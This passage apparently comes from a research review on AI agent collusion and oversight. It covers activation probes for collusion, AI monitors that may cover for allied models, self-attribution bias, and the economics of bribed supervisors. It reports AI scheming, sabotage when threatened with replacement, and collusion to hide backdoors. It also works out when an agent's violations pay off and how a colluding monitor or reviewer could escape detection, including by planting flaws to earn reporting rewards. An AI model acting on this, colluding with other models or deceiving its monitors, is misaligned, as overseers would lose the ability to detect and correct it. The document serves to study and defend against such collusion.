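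An attempt counted as successful if every colluder voted for the target, which happened in 412 runs. These runs are easy to find from the votes. A rule that flagged every run with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 without using a model, but it found nothing before the vote. Two language models that read the discussion also did much worse without the votes, falling from 0.97 to 0.67.

The control is to score each run before the vote and include failed attempts at collusion. Mohsin and Rahman write that NARCBench scored its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues' own account of NARCBench is less clear, because one passage describes averaging activations over the three discussion rounds and another refers to the final recommendation. They kept only the collusive runs in which both colluders voted for the target.

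### Reading the instruction

Some of the 1,900 comparison runs included agents that Mohsin and Rahman call decliners. These received the same secret brief as the colluders, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to go along with it. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46).

A second detector, AcMAS, had the same problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AcMAS, which averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations point too far from that average. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it because its code wasn't public. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 76% of agents that coordinated honestly in private. This is less damaging for AcMAS than for a collusion probe, because AcMAS was built to find agents that an attacker has compromised, for example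 with a malicious prompt. An operator would want to know about such a prompt even if the agent ignored it.

The control is to include agents that receive the instruction and refuse it. A new probe trained with these decliners among the honest examples seemed to fix the problem. It separated colluders from decliners perfectly, and before the vote it caught 86% of attempts with 1% false alarms. But it could have done this by detecting the sentence about refusing. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the brief and the private messages and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC for colluders against decliners fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

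Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, because the probe's training data included no colluder's messages without the brief. Another test left the input unchanged, and its result points the same way as the drop. In some runs, the colluders received the brief but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of those where the colluders acted.

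### Surface features and the limits of the public record

Even a classifier given only the length and number of an agent's messages, its place in the speaking order and the size of the committee separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, though it reached only 0.54 against decliners. Running such a classifier alongside the probe serves as a control, showing how well these features work by themselves. Mohsin and Rahman also wrote every instruction in five ways and always tested the probe on a wording not used in training, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising phrases.

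Their third pitfall, after the outcome and the instruction, concerns comparisons between probes and monitors that read messages. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. A monitor that reads only the public discussion may fail on these attempts, however capable it is, because the discussion contains little evidence of collusion. As a control, the researchers estimated the best such a monitor could do by labelling which option each public message supported and training a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 5% of attempts and the probe caught 86%.

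Their own results exceed the 5% they call a ceiling. A simple word-count classifier caught 20% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate, and a Mistral model reading the discussion caught 25%. The 5% is an estimate of what agents' stated positions reveal, and other features of their messages evidently reveal more. The probe's lead still can't count as evidence that it reads decisions, because the probe had access to the brief, while the methods that read the messages did not.

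### Probes for decisions and hidden goals

Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations reflect an agent's decision to collude by giving agents identical briefs and letting each choose whether to join. They then trained a probe to separate the agents that joined from those that refused. The probe couldn't rely on the brief, because both groups had received it. It separated the two groups in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. With the brief removed, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

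So the decision is detectable in the model's internal activity, but this probe is less reliable as an alarm. At its best, it caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. Its most frequent mistakes involved honest agents that had agreed on something in private. Training it on more examples didn't help.

In another test, the researchers removed the instruction and trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights. In a pilot, these agents voted for the target 96% of the time, though their prompts did not mention it. The probe trained with decliners had not been trained on such agents, yet it distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995 from agents trained on honest replies. The probe therefore responds to more than the wording of an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active goal of colluding, whatever the source, though it might also be detecting some other trace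 left by training on the colluders' replies.

### Erasing the probe's direction

To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, the researchers erased the probe's direction, w, from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing. If w has length one, this means replacing each activation vector h with h − (w · h)w, which sets the probe's score to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

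| Change to the colluders' activations | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Erase a random direction | 43% |
| Erase the probe's direction | 26% (95% interval 18% to 35%) |

Erasing a random direction made no difference, so tampering with the activations isn't enough to explain the drop in successful collusion. Something along the probe's direction helps these agents collude successfully, but collusion doesn't depend on it entirely, since they still succeeded about a quarter of the time without it. Adding the direction to the activations of agents that declined to collude didn't make them collude, even at strengths that garbled their text.

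The experiment doesn't identify what the direction represents. Erasing it could weaken the agent's decision to collude, its grasp of its secret brief, or its ability to work with a partner. Erasing the same direction in agents that are coordinating honestly would help narrow this down. If their teamwork suffered too, the direction would have more to do with cooperation in general than with collusion.

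### Collusion that nobody asked for

Probes have done much worse when agents started colluding without being told to. Rose and colleagues tested theirs in a setting where two agents review each other's work but can't send enough text to check it properly, and sometimes approve it anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Some of the approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance on published runs from the same setting. A word-count classifier reached 0.89 on those runs because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

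Rose and colleagues also recreated part of the OpenAI message-board incident with gpt-oss-120b. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution for others, far too few to test a probe.

### How many alerts would be real?

Suppose that one interaction in 1,000 is collusive, and a probe catches 80% of those while raising false alarms on 1% of honest interactions. In 100,000 interactions, 100 are collusive and the probe catches 80. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. Only 80 of the 1,079 alerts, about 7%, are real. In general, if p is the share of interactions that are collusive, r the share of those that the probe catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

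share of alerts that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The next table applies this to some of Mohsin and Rahman's results, still assuming one collusive interaction in 1,000.

| Probe | Caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts per 100,000 | False alerts per 100,000 | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| The same, if false alarms rise to 4% | 80% | 4% | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |
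| Trained with decliners, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| Trained on free choices | 45% | 1% | 45 | 999 | 4% |
| Trained on free choices, stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee and code-review tasks, it still ranked runs well, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. An operator would have to reset the threshold for each new task, using honest runs from that task.

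Low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to measure. The 0.1% rows are based on about four false alarms in 3,894 runs. NARCBench had at most 36 honest runs for each set of new tasks, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of nearly 3% or more.

A second check could remove many of the false alerts. Kramár and colleagues had a language model read only the requests for which their probe gave an uncertain result, fewer than one in ten, and the two together missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. This may work less well for collusion, because a second model that saw only the public discussion would have little evidence to confirm an alert in the 57% of attempts where no colluder had argued for the target. The operator would also need a second model it could trust.

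### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from every agent, and labelled examples from the same model | Collusion unlike its training examples |
| Message reader | The agents' messages, including private ones if possible | Plans that no agent puts into words |
| Outcome statistics, such as coalition advantage | Results, and an estimate of what honest agents would have achieved | Failed attempts, and everything before the results are in |

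Companies that run open models can read the activations themselves. For closed models, usually only the developer can, though it could run probes on its customers' behalf. A probe also works for only one model and needs access to that model's activations, as in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). If a team mixes agents from two developers, each developer would have to run its own probe and share the scores before anyone could judge the group.

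An operator that can read every agent's prompt may not need a probe to find an instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman consider probes more useful when the operator can't see the instruction, for example because an attacker hid it in a document the agent read, or because the agent picked up the goal in training.

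## AI monitors: what follows if monitor and monitored model may be allies

A probe needs access to a model's activations, but a second language model can check an agent using only what the agent writes and does. Developers often give this job to a capable model, because agents produce too much for people to read and a weaker model may not be able to follow it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes projects in which most of what an agent reads comes from other agents. In one, dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check.

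The best model for monitoring a company's agents is often the one they already run on. A company that uses it is assuming that the monitor and the agents won't collude.

### Four parts of the non-collusion assumption

A monitor won't collude if at least one of these is true:

- It can't recognise the model it checks as an ally.
- It has no wish to help.
- The two can't settle on a common plan.
- Someone would catch the monitor, and it expects this.

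An operator who is sure of one of the four doesn't need the other three. If each had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But the failures probably aren't independent, because training that gives two copies the same unwanted goal gives each a reason to help the other and makes it easier for each to predict what the other will do.

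The need to recognise an ally doesn't look like a reliable barrier to collusion between a monitor and the model it monitors. OpenAI's agents found partners through traces of shared tasks, and a monitor often has much more information, including the agent's full record. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, saboteurs from several model families chose fellow saboteurs as their reviewers more often than chance. A monitor willing to help any AI system wouldn't need to recognise a specific ally.

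The plan can also be very simple, because a colluding monitor only has to approve what it sees, whereas partners in Decrypto had to invent hints that an eavesdropper couldn't read. The monitored model has the harder decision, since it has to risk a violation before it knows how the monitor will respond.

Suppose an honest monitor catches 90% of violations, and the monitored model thinks there is a 30% chance that its monitor is an ally that will let everything through. The model then expects a violation to succeed with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If it gains G from success and loses L from getting caught, a violation has positive expected value when 0.37G > 0.63L, which means G must be more than about 1.7 times L. If the model were certain that the monitor was honest, G would have to be more than nine times L. The possibility of an ally therefore makes violations more tempting, even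 if the monitor is honest.

A colluding monitor is hard to catch because all it does is fail to raise an alarm, which honest monitors sometimes do too. Suppose an honest monitor misses 10% of violations and a cautious colluder misses 20%. In a test with 20 known violations, the colluder would miss four on average, but an honest monitor would miss at least four about 13% of the time. With 200 known violations, the colluder would miss 40 on average, and an honest monitor would miss at least 40 less than once in ten thousand tests. An operator will rarely know of 200 real violations, so they have to plant most of them, and the test only works if the monitor can't tell the planted violations from real ones.

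### Inability, bias and deliberate help

A reviewer may approve a backdoor for any of three reasons. It may be unable to find the flaw, whoever wrote the code. It may be able to find the flaw but be biased, because the code's presentation or familiar look makes it seem safer. Or it may see the flaw and approve the code anyway to help the writer.

A tester can distinguish inability, bias and deliberate help by keeping the code the same and changing its context. A reviewer that misses a flaw in anonymous code, even when asked directly to look for that kind of flaw, is probably unable to find it. One that finds the flaw in anonymous code but misses it when the code looks like its own work is biased. A verdict that depends on what a warning would do to the model that wrote the code would be evidence of deliberate help, for example if the reviewer stays silent only when a warning would get that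 model shut down.

Inability, bias and collusion also call for different remedies. A more capable reviewer should make fewer mistakes through inability, and changing how the code is presented may remove a bias. Neither would stop deliberate collusion, and a more capable reviewer might be better at hiding it.

### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models go easy on their own work. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions such as code changes and emails, and varied only how the action reached the model:

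- In the baseline format, the action appeared in a new conversation, as something the user had pasted in.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

In one experiment, models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation (the baseline format), its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that it ranked a broken fix above a working one about 1% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.92 with the previous-turn format and 0.89 with the same-turn format. In the same-turn format, where GPT-5 had just written the fixes, it made this mistake about 11% of the time.

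Most of the change came from GPT-5 rating broken fixes too highly. Its ratings of working fixes rose less. A bias that raised all ratings equally would matter less, because the operator could correct for it by moving the threshold.

Khullar and colleagues also planted code comments that led models to write insecure patches, such as ones open to database attacks. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the format presented the patch as the monitor's own. In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline format but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

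Knowing that it wrote a patch doesn't seem to be enough to bias a model's rating. When Khullar and colleagues used the baseline format and simply told models that they had written a patch, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of those for patches with no named author. The bias appeared when the patch came from the model's own side of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a commitment that affects later judgement, as it does in people. Giving one of the models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

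The weak effect of naming the author is also mild evidence against deliberate help in these models. A model that wanted to protect its own work could have done so once told the work was its own. The evidence is only mild because a bad rating had no consequences for the author and because the models date from 2024 and 2025.

A developer could easily overlook the bias. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the two formats that presented them as Claude's own. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, so they may see no problem until the monitor starts rating its own work.

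The bias also varies between models and tasks. In one test, ten models judged essays they hadn't written. When the format presented an essay as the model's own, three models were more lenient on average and seven were harsher. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long, multi-step projects, which coding agents now often work on.

In the code-review example, the second copy of the model reads the change in a new conversation, so it should largely avoid this bias. But the bias would affect a coding agent asked to review a change it had just made in the same conversation. Its approvals would look much like collusion to an engineer reading only the log, even though the agent had no ally or plan. Khullar and colleagues conclude that failures resembling collusion can occur without scheming, so finding them doesn't prove scheming.

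### Do models favour their own family?

A monitor in a new conversation might still prefer work that resembles its own. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, checked for this while studying whether monitors can use English descriptions of a model's activations. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote short, accurate accounts of conversations, then produced false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge had to pick the accurate account from up to nine.

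A Qwen judge had no advantage over a DeepSeek judge with the accounts that Qwen wrote, though it might have had one if judges favoured their own family. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.988 when it could read the conversation, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company, scored 0.999. With only the descriptions of activations, they scored 0.605 and 0.615. Even the model that had written the accounts gained no more from the descriptions than DeepSeek did.

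The judges read the accounts as outside material, a format in which Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias mostly disappeared, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. It is a limited test of family favouritism. Qwen wrote both the true and the false accounts, so a judge that favoured Qwen's writing would have favoured both. No account described misconduct, so the test couldn't show whether a judge would protect a model that had misbehaved.

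Studies that compare work from different model families often find that judges prefer their own family's work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared support for the same answer from judges in the family that wrote it and from other judges. Every family tested significantly preferred its own answers. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. Each word fragment in an answer from the judge's own family was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as in other answers, and controlling for this reduced the preference by 61%. The remaining preference could have many causes, including similar standards for what makes a good answer.

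Judges' bias toward their own model family can be small, though. In *Re-Search* (2026), which scored models on a questioning game about research papers, each of three judges rated its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. The Qwen judge still ranked its own family last. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a small study of an AI dental-hygiene coach, found that no judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own family.

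A slight preference would mainly affect borderline cases. If a monitor raises an alarm at a risk of 7 out of 10 and favouritism lowers its ratings by 0.3, it will miss only the cases that deserve a rating between 7 and 7.3. In the more extreme cases of self-attribution bias, a 9 becomes a 0, so the monitor would miss even an obvious violation.

### Would a monitor want to help?

Models sometimes treat other models as if their interests mattered. Cassel and colleagues call this welfare regard, a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. They placed five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven simulated workplaces. In one, an agent was using all the places in a queue for shared computers when another agent arrived and couldn't start its work, and the researchers measured how often the first agent gave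 up places. In another, the agent managed a subordinate that had received abusive comments on its code, and they measured how often the agent offered comfort.

Claude showed the most regard overall and GPT the least, but the results depended heavily on the situation. Grok almost never comforted anyone, yet it was the most willing to give up its place in the queue.

The agents also knew which model they were dealing with. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for members of their own family, while Grok showed less for another Grok. Averaged across the workplaces, the gaps between own-family and other recipients reached 13 percentage points. When the other agent was also Claude, Claude's reasoning acknowledged being influenced by this 10% of the time and denied it 3% of the time. Most of its transcripts didn't mention the other agent's identity at all, so a person reading them for signs of favouritism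 would often find nothing. (Cassel and colleagues could see only summaries of the reasoning for every model except Kimi.)

Nobody has shown that this kind of regard leads to collusion, as Cassel and colleagues acknowledge. Comforting another agent is very different from hiding its backdoor. But they worry that surveillance, modification and shutdown, which developers use for safety, can all look like harms to an AI system. A monitor that cared about the model it checked might therefore have a reason to protect it from these measures. They also point out that regard could help safety, since agents may behave more predictably when other agents treat them well.

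*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes how Google tested whether its Gemini 3 models would undermine oversight. In one task, the model reviewed a series of changes to real internal software, including an upgrade to the system that watches models for scheming. A model trying to weaken oversight could have found an excuse to reverse the upgrade, but the task itself gave it no reason to. Google also ran simulated scenarios, where Gemini models misbehaved about 2% to 3% of the time, often because of the prompt more than any lasting goal. In a scenario where a spreadsheet recommended replacing the model, sabotage fell from 6.2% to 0.2% when researchers removed a sentence about wiping its weights.

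Google concluded that its models didn't appear to be consistently misaligned, although prompts could lead them into sophisticated scheming. This is encouraging evidence that the models aren't inclined to undermine monitoring, but a model that won't disable a monitor might still judge a familiar model too leniently when acting as the monitor itself. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which usually made Gemini behave more safely. Even a model that never misbehaves in 300 trials could have a true failure rate of about 1%.

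A more direct test would compare the model's verdicts when an agent it has reason to see as an ally commits a violation with its verdicts when a stranger commits the same one.

### Why repeated checks don't restore safety

An unreliable monitor will probably catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, provided the monitor is honest and its mistakes are independent. If it catches 90% of violations, the chance that it misses three in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001.

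Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the monitor always helps its ally, and that otherwise it is honest. The chance that it misses all three is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.3007.

| Violations in a row | Honest monitor misses all | 30% chance that it always helps | It helps in a random 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 0.05 |
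| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.3000 | 0.00005 |

The chance of missing every violation never falls below 30%, however many there are, because a monitor that always helps the monitored model will approve them all. The last column describes a monitor that decides afresh each time. Both kinds of monitor are equally likely to miss a single violation, but over ten violations the one that decides afresh will almost certainly raise an alarm. An operator who knows only that a monitor catches 63% of violations on average can't tell which kind it is.

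Asking the same monitor to look again has the same problem. So does running several copies of it, if whatever makes one copy collude makes the others collude too. The 30% is an invented figure, but a smaller one would lower the floor without removing it. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor always helps the monitored model, it is still about 11 times as likely as an honest monitor to miss all three violations.

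The arithmetic also applies to monitors without bad intentions. An honest monitor that can't see a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time, and a biased one may approve its own work every time. But a monitor that deliberately helps its ally may behave differently in a test. If a monitor catches a planted violation that it took for a real one by its ally, the operator can rule out that it helps its ally every time. If it could recognise the plant, the operator learns nothing from its passing the test, and the chance that it is colluding remains 30%.

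### Supervisors who take bribes

Economists have studied the same problem in companies and government agencies. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses an organisation with an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker that the owner can't see, for instance that the job was easier than the worker claims. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't forge it. The worker gains if it stays hidden, and can offer the supervisor a share of that gain to hide it.

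The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor for evidence. Suppose hiding the evidence is worth B to the worker, and that a fraction k of any bribe reaches the supervisor, with the rest lost to the trouble of paying in secret. The most the supervisor can gain from silence is kB, so a reward r is enough to prevent collusion if

r ≥ kB.

If B is $100 and only 40% of a bribe gets through, a reward of $40 is enough. The owner can also make bribes harder to pay, which lowers k, or give the worker less to gain from concealment, which lowers B. All three can have drawbacks. Limiting what the worker stands to gain, for example, may weaken the incentive to work hard.

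An AI monitor doesn't need a bribe to stay silent about an ally's violation. If the violation is worth B to the ally, and the monitor values the ally's success at a fraction a of that, silence is worth aB to the monitor. Blocking secret payments doesn't remove this incentive, so the reward for reporting has to be at least aB. For two copies that fully share a goal, a is 1, so the reward must match the full value of what the violation would achieve. If the goal is valuable enough, no reward the developer can offer will be sufficient.

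It is also unclear what would count as a reward for a language model. A human supervisor can spend money, but a reward in training changes how the model later behaves. Training might make honest reporting a habit, which could work better than paying for honesty. It could also teach the model to report only in the kinds of cases where developers can check the answer, because they can reward only those.

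In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort later studied colluders who keep secrets from one another as well as from their employer. Each has to bargain without knowing what a deal is worth to the other, which can make collusion harder, and an employer can exploit this. Two copies of one model may have fewer such secrets, since each already knows a great deal about how the other reasons.

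*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000) studies people whose private information is related. If two workers know similar things, an employer can ask both and penalise them when their answers don't fit together. This gets the truth very cheaply from workers who don't collude, but colluders can agree on matching lies. A developer who asks two copies of a model to check each other's answers relies on the same method. Because the copies may also collude, their agreement is weak evidence that either is honest.

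### Drexler's case that collusion is preventable

K. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can readily avoid collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people, an argument he returned to in the essay *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022). He wants developers to arrange untrusted systems so that deceiving people would require cooperation that is hard to achieve.

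His argument starts from the fact that a lie survives only if every system able to expose it stays quiet. Developers can choose many systems that differ in training, knowledge and purpose, assign some to propose solutions and others to find faults, and reward those that find faults. They can also limit what the systems remember and which others they can communicate with, which prevents them from negotiating or building trust. To deceive people, a system would then have to rely on all the others, including unfamiliar ones assigned to expose it, independently going along.

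If each of five critics independently had a 30% chance of colluding, the chance that all five would collude would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance of a common cause, such as a shared flaw in training, that would lead all five to collude. The total is then about 5.2%, and adding more critics can't bring it below 5%. Drexler's case therefore depends more on how different the systems are than on how many there are.

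Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that sufficiently capable systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, without communicating. He also argues that systems with different goals might still find it best to cooperate with one another and leave people out. If he is right, isolating the systems and varying their goals would both stop working at some level of ability. Drexler replies, in part, that developers don't have to build every system as an agent with its own long-term goals. A system that answers one question and then stops has little to gain from colluding with other systems.

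Experiments with current models support Drexler on some points. Models have often been clumsy at hidden coordination, and copies of one model had no clear advantage in Decrypto or in markets. But the two disagree about much more capable systems, and these results are weak evidence about those.

A practical objection is that systems from different companies may be more alike than they look. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes on one another's output, so they could share blind spots and unwanted habits.

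The argument also depends on a dissenter telling someone who can act on the warning. Some of OpenAI's agents objected to the attack on Hugging Face, but investigators found none that tried to tell a human. A warning is also of little use if people can't judge whether it is correct, particularly when several other systems confidently deny it.

### Varied models, separate information and rewards for reporting

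The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much a second monitor might help. In each case below, an agent commits three violations. The original monitor catches 90% of violations when honest, but there is a 30% chance that it always helps its ally. The figures are invented, and honest mistakes are assumed to be independent.

| Second monitor | Chance that both miss all three violations |
|---|---|
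| None | 30% |
| A copy that colludes whenever the original does | 30% |
| A different model that colludes in 80% of the cases where the original does | 24% |
| A different model with its own, independent 30% chance of colluding | 9% |
| A weaker model that catches only 60% but never colludes | 2% |

The weaker model helps most here, although it misses 40% of violations. Its misses don't depend on the agent's alliances, so each repeated violation gives it another chance to catch the agent. This is a reason to depart from the usual practice of choosing the most capable monitor available, but it applies only to violations that the weaker model can understand. If a backdoor is so subtle that the weaker model always misses it, the chance that it escapes detection goes back up to 30%.

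Choosing a different model as the monitor doesn't guarantee less collusion. In the pricing experiments, some mixtures of models came closer to the monopoly profit than either model did alone. An operator would have to test the particular pair.

Another option is to give monitors less information about whom they are checking. The operator can remove the author's name, start a new conversation for each review, and prevent monitors from seeing one another's verdicts or leaving text where other agents can read it. A new conversation also avoids most self-attribution bias. Laffont and Martimort give an economic reason for dividing information in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). If two regulators each see only part of a firm's affairs, neither knows exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm, which makes corrupt deals harder to strike.

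Giving a monitor less context can make collusion less likely, but an honest monitor will also miss more violations. Suppose that removing information lowers an honest monitor's catch rate from 90% to 80%, and lowers the chance that the monitor always covers for the monitored model from 30% to 10%. The chance of missing three violations in a row then falls from about 30% to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³, or about 11%. If the initial chance of collusion were only 0.1%, the same drop in catch rate would make things worse, because the extra honest mistakes would outweigh any reduction in collusion.

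Developers can also reward monitors for reporting violations, but they need to discourage false alarms. Suppose a monitor gains r for a correct report and loses f for a false one. If it estimates the probability of a violation as p, reporting increases its expected reward when pr > (1 − p)f. With r = 9 and f = 1, it should report whenever p is above 10%.

If the monitor also values its ally's success, reporting a real violation costs it aB, and the condition becomes

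p(r − aB) > (1 − p)f.

With aB = 5, the monitor reports only when p is above 20%. Once aB reaches 9, it never reports, however certain it is. A monitor partly loyal to the monitored model would therefore report the clearest cases and let the doubtful ones pass, and an operator might mistake this for caution.

Rewards also allow a different kind of collusion. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't forge evidence, but an AI agent that writes code can create real flaws for an allied reviewer to find. The reviewer would collect the reward for each one and build an excellent record of catching flaws. An operator who rewards reports therefore also has to track where the flaws come from and make sure the writer loses at least as much from a reported flaw as the reviewer gains.
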